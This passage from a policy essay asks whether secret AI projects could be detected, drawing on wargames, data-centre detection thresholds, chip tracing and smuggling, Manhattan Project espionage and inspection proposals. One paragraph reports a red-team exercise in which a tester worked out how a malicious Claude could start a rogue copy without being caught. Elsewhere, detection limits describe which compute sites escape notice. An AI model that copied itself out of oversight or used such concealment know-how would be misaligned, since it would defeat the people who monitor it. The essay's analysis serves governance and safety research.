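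Players who were behind often behaved as if losing would be permanent. In quite a few games, they attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think these players felt justified because no treaty protected their independence, so a rival's success looked like a threat to their existence. The researchers now consider guarantees of independence critical in any world where one AI system dominates. As in the payoff example, making defeat less severe would weaken the motive to fight, provided that something stopped the winner from breaking its guarantee.

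Secrecy made matters worse. Theft of AI systems or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams with poor security often discovered near the end of a game that they had lost their lead. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or develop the AI together, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one powerful team cheated. Building up military forces sometimes caused less instability than building up the capacity for cyberattacks, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because everyone could see the military forces. They also note that players seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms, which might have made players more willing to use them.

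The games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The observations come from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory and on reports for clients. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people in Europe and North America. Many were already interested in the risks of AI, and few had any experience of governing China. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, because they wanted players to take rapid change seriously.

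The rules also make motives hard to identify, because a team that has been given victory conditions may race just to win the game. To test Hoffman's first claim, facilitators could tell some teams that a rival believed sole control was worth its downsides, tell other teams that no rival believed this, and compare how they played. Testing the second claim would need a different game. Every team in Intelligence Rising knows from the start who else is playing, so the sessions can show how people react to a known rival's secret progress, but not to a rival they have never heard of.

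## Could an ambitious AI project stay hidden today?

An AI project needs chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that these needs would make a state's superintelligence project very hard to keep secret. Rivals could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and its data centres would be large enough for satellites to see easily. But a rival that has found a data centre still doesn't know how capable the AI is, how it works or what its owners want it for.

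### Power, buildings and chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre can get before outsiders can no longer detect it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that many AI developers use.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | What an observer sees from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building |
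| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |

The world probably has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. If such a search finds nothing, that is strong evidence against an undisguised 10 MW site but almost no evidence against a 1 MW one. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

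Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden data centre, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 MW. That is nearly four times the roughly 130 MW that 100,000 H100s draw, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The same paper notes that some naval reactors generate comparable amounts, so a state might not need the public grid.

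Chips are easier to follow, because few factories make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalogue whose compilers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The compilers have located the buildings for just 15 percent of the chips, though they looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

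Smuggling makes such counts less reliable. Epoch AI, the research group behind the catalogue, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations cover about 300,000, so if the central estimate is right, journalists and investigators missed more than half. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 alone between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. A smuggled chip isn't necessarily part of a secret project, since a well-known company may be running it in a well-known building. But if specialists can't estimate the total to within a factor of five, they are unlikely to notice every missing batch of 10,000 chips.

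Governments could do better by cooperating. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, describing the same plan, say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare.

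Neither figure measures the chance of catching a covert project. The untraced 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000 chips, and the danger depends on how many of them one project holds. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state that hid that much computing power would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage from it. The state would presumably need less time if it could copy better methods from projects working in the open.

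These estimates are less reassuring if the owner is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. How much this matters depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. Four proposed international agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would pass the lowest limit in three days but would need about eight years to pass the highest. A site with 100,000 would pass the highest in under ten months.

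*The Manhattan Trap* is probably right about a project that needs the largest data centres in the world. Its argument weakens as developers learn to build equally capable AI with less computing power, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms and chips to keep reducing the amount needed.

People can also expose a hidden project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, careless talk, whistleblowers and official interviews as sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds data-centre suppliers, which sell many specialised components besides chips, as well as news reports and social media posts about construction. This evidence is also scarcer for smaller sites, because they employ fewer people and buy less.

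### Signs that a crash programme is near

Outsiders can also ask whether the field is advanced enough for a secret programme to succeed. Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes a point at which money could suddenly buy rapid progress towards AGI, and compares this with the history of nuclear physics. The United States could have spent 40 percent of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts that separate teams could work on, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives.

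Levin and Maas look for six signs that AI has reached the same stage:

- Researchers have divided the remaining work into well-defined problems.
- They can predict how much performance a given amount of computing power, data or training time will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare discoveries by exceptional people.
- There are several ways round each likely obstacle, and teams can try them at once.
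- Experiments give results quickly.
- People with inside knowledge change their behaviour. A laboratory may suddenly seek and get far more money, or a government may turn nationalistic about AI research or start paying companies for purposes it won't explain.

The first five describe the whole field, so they can make a hidden programme more likely without indicating who is running it. Only the behaviour of insiders points to anyone in particular, and it has become harder to interpret because spending that would once have suggested a crash programme now looks like ordinary business. When Levin and Maas wrote, they were reassured that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They estimated that a crash programme would cost about $80 billion a year, based on the share of national income that the atomic bomb and the Moon landing each took at their peak, and thought only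 a few rich states could afford it. Alibaba alone has since announced more than $53 billion of AI investment.

The signs could also start the race they are supposed to warn of. Levin and Maas expect a state that sees them to reason that if it can sprint to AGI, so can the other side, and to start at once even if it isn't sure the moment has come. They think this could happen even if no state wanted AGI for conquest, with states racing to defend themselves against a programme nobody has seen. They still prefer public yardsticks to governments guessing in private. Governments have guessed wrong before. From 1983 to 1993, the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year pursuing something like AGI, decades too early.

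Levin and Maas also argued that a secret American or Chinese crash programme would at least have caused persistent rumours. The Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt this. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Alex Wellerstein judges that the project's security largely succeeded against the Axis powers, American politicians and the public, but failed against the Soviet Union. A rival government may know all about a project that newspapers and smaller rivals without good spies have not heard of.

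### How far ahead is a known laboratory?

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn that the company had reached that level of capability by the release date, but not when it got there or what it has built since.

Some outsiders have begun to study AI models before their release. Wiblin (2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining being a malicious version of its model Claude and working out how to start a rogue copy without being caught. The visit was part of an effort by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, to assess models while they are still secret and only one company is using them. It shows that a company can let outsiders study its unreleased work. But the visit was a study of danger, so it provides little evidence of how many months a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one.

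A few months of hidden work would matter much more if AI took over AI research, because they might then produce as much progress as years at the old pace. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it at least plausible that companies would want to automate their research in secret if doing so produced extremely powerful systems within a few months. It also lists reasons why they might fail to keep it secret. They may have to serve an up-to-date model to many customers to train the next one. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. Employees are more likely to talk as the secret becomes more important and more of them know it.

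These obstacles are real but vary in strength. The need for customers limits secrecy only if customers teach the model something the company can't produce itself. Foreign agencies that discovered the project would tell their own governments, and perhaps nobody else. A leak takes time to happen and to be believed, perhaps more than a few months.

A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that if secrecy works, a leading project can't know that it is ahead. The cautious assumption is that its rivals are at least as far along, so it will put as little as it can into safety. Arthur Compton reasoned similarly about the Germans in 1942. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance of rivals' strength often makes teams more careful, but those teams weigh every strength a rival might have instead of assuming the worst.

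### Stolen techniques and the atomic spies

A few people can leak a lot of information from a secret programme. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test in August 1949. Having two sources mattered because the Soviet scientists feared American disinformation and what Stalin would do to them if the test failed.

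The design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western Allies had tried to corner. The poorer ore that the Soviets had was better suited to making plutonium than to making the simpler uranium bomb. Stolen knowledge thus weakened a policy of controlling materials. A rival could similarly weaken export controls on AI chips by stealing methods that get more out of the chips it already has.

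Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, two or three years later than it did. Michael Gordin points out that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that it may have reduced their uncertainty without saving any time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess but accepts a similar one, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Even two years may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans.

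Much less is known about espionage against AI developers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 investigation in which the investigators talked to national security officials and data centre operators. They heard of one attack that stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. This one anonymous case shows that such theft happens, but not how often, or whether it helped anyone catch up. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

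The Soviet scientists couldn't be sure of the bomb design until they had built a bomb, but a thief who takes a model's weights can test them by running the model, given enough chips. To build the next model, the thief also needs the developer's methods, and how easy those are to steal depends on what they are. If AI improves mainly because developers build bigger systems, there may be no single idea worth stealing, and a rival short of chips couldn't build systems that big anyway. If a few abstract insights make the difference, one well-placed person could pass them on. Much of what good researchers know, such as a sense of which experiments are worth trying, is harder to steal than weights or insights, and a rival may have to hire the researchers to get it.

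*The Manhattan Trap* describes a dilemma for any state that races. If rivals can steal its work, they will keep pace and it will gain little from racing, but if they can't, they have reason to attack before it finishes. Extreme security may also put off talented people and concentrate the project in a few places that one strike could destroy.

Leaks, like shared code, make a lasting lead less likely, so they should make an optimist less tempted to try for a singleton. But spying also creates enemies. The discovery of a spy in 1946 showed how far the Soviets had infiltrated the Allied nuclear programme, and it may have reduced the chance of placing nuclear weapons under international control.

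### Can anyone observe a project's aims?

Measuring a project's power, size or test scores would not show whether it wants sole control or only wants to keep up, at least until it used its lead. People inside the project know more, but perhaps not enough to be sure. OpenAI's founders, for example, still doubted one another's motives after working together for nearly two years.

The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important atomic spies, is a more extreme case. His colleagues worked beside him for years without discovering that he was spying for the Soviet Union. In his 1950 confession, he described keeping one part of himself at ease with his fellow scientists while another part spied on them. He told the British that he no longer believed in subordinating his conscience to the Communist Party. After his release from prison, he told Soviet intelligence officers that bourgeois ideology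 had misled him and that he had since corrected himself. Historians can't be certain which account was sincere, because each suited its audience.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will make human sources more important. It argues that technical spying will become cheap, but that AI will also fill the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. A source who hears what leaders tell one another in private would probably give a rival the best available evidence of their aims. But that evidence would only cover the leaders' present intentions, which might change once they had won.

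Outsiders can check how free a project would be to act on bad intentions. They can ask who can give the AI orders, whose consent those people need, and whether anyone else could shut the system down. A rival's aims matter less if foreign inspectors can have its chips switched off.

### What inspection would reveal, and to whom

A law requiring developers to report on their unreleased models would mainly reveal the progress of companies that the government already knows about and can punish. Hidden projects wouldn't file reports, and the law wouldn't apply to foreign ones. Protecting whistleblowers could do more to reveal that a project exists, because it takes only one insider who objects. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection.

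Evaluators can see a company's progress directly, and perhaps some of its techniques, but only if the company lets them in. Their effect on a race depends on whom they may tell. If they report only to the company, its rivals learn nothing new. If they publish how capable its models are, the rivals learn how close the race is, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model can make everyone less careful.

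An international agreement with inspections would do the most to expose a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding chips that were already hidden. They expect the monitoring and tracking to remain feasible even as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. Inspectors can watch each known chip and, as a last resort, cut its power. Governments could also halt production of advanced chips, because few factories make them. The search for hidden chips fails first, but a register that follows chips from factory to data centre would at least keep the hidden stock from growing.

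According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology in the AI Futures Project's plan would take another one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost less than $10 billion, then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with the price of the chips, but the estimates come from people who favour the plan. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which they acknowledge may prove harder to overcome than the technical ones.

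Inspection can also expose secrets worth protecting. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that this risk probably rules out arms control for AI in general, but expects a superintelligence project to be distinct enough for inspectors to check without seeing much else. It suggests that states keep military AI out of the data centres where they train their most advanced systems, so that inspectors don't see it.

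A very large AI data centre is easy to recognise, but what happens inside seems easier to hide. The same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run automated research, and only someone with access to their activity can tell which. Engineers are working on ways to limit what that person learns. Cryptographic proofs could confirm which training run took place without disclosing its contents, and meters outside the chips could check that power use and network traffic match what the owner declared.

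Even a careful disclosure can help a rival more than intended. In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report left out important details. General Groves thought those details were what mattered, but his critics thought the general outline would save the Soviets time. Gordin mostly agrees with the critics, because Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new workers. Similarly, an inspector who published only which approach had worked for an AI system might give away the most useful information.

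Withholding everything also has drawbacks. Wellerstein warns that secrecy rules tend to outlast the reasons for them and may not stop a technology from spreading. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that secrecy could keep researchers from noticing that an AI system has dangerous goals.

### Which kind of secrecy matters most?

Hidden progress inside known projects now looks like the greatest worry. The largest known developers have far more chips than anyone is likely to be able to hide, so an undisclosed breakthrough would be more dangerous if one of them made it than if an unknown group did. Rivals could count every chip such a developer owns and still not know whether AI had begun to do most of its research. Not knowing the developer's aims makes this uncertainty more frightening, but a developer that wanted a singleton would also need the capability to impose one.

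Hoffman's fear of a hidden project is therefore most plausible for a secret programme inside a well-known company or ministry, using computers that outsiders already know about. An unknown organisation with a data centre as big as the largest is much less plausible.

One can be fairly confident that a determined search would find an undisguised site well above 10 MW. One can be much less confident about smaller or deliberately hidden sites, and there is even less public evidence on how far laboratories are ahead of their own products. The ranking depends on how much computing power a decisive advantage would take. If 10,000 chips were enough, unknown projects would become the greater danger, and satellites would be little help in finding them.
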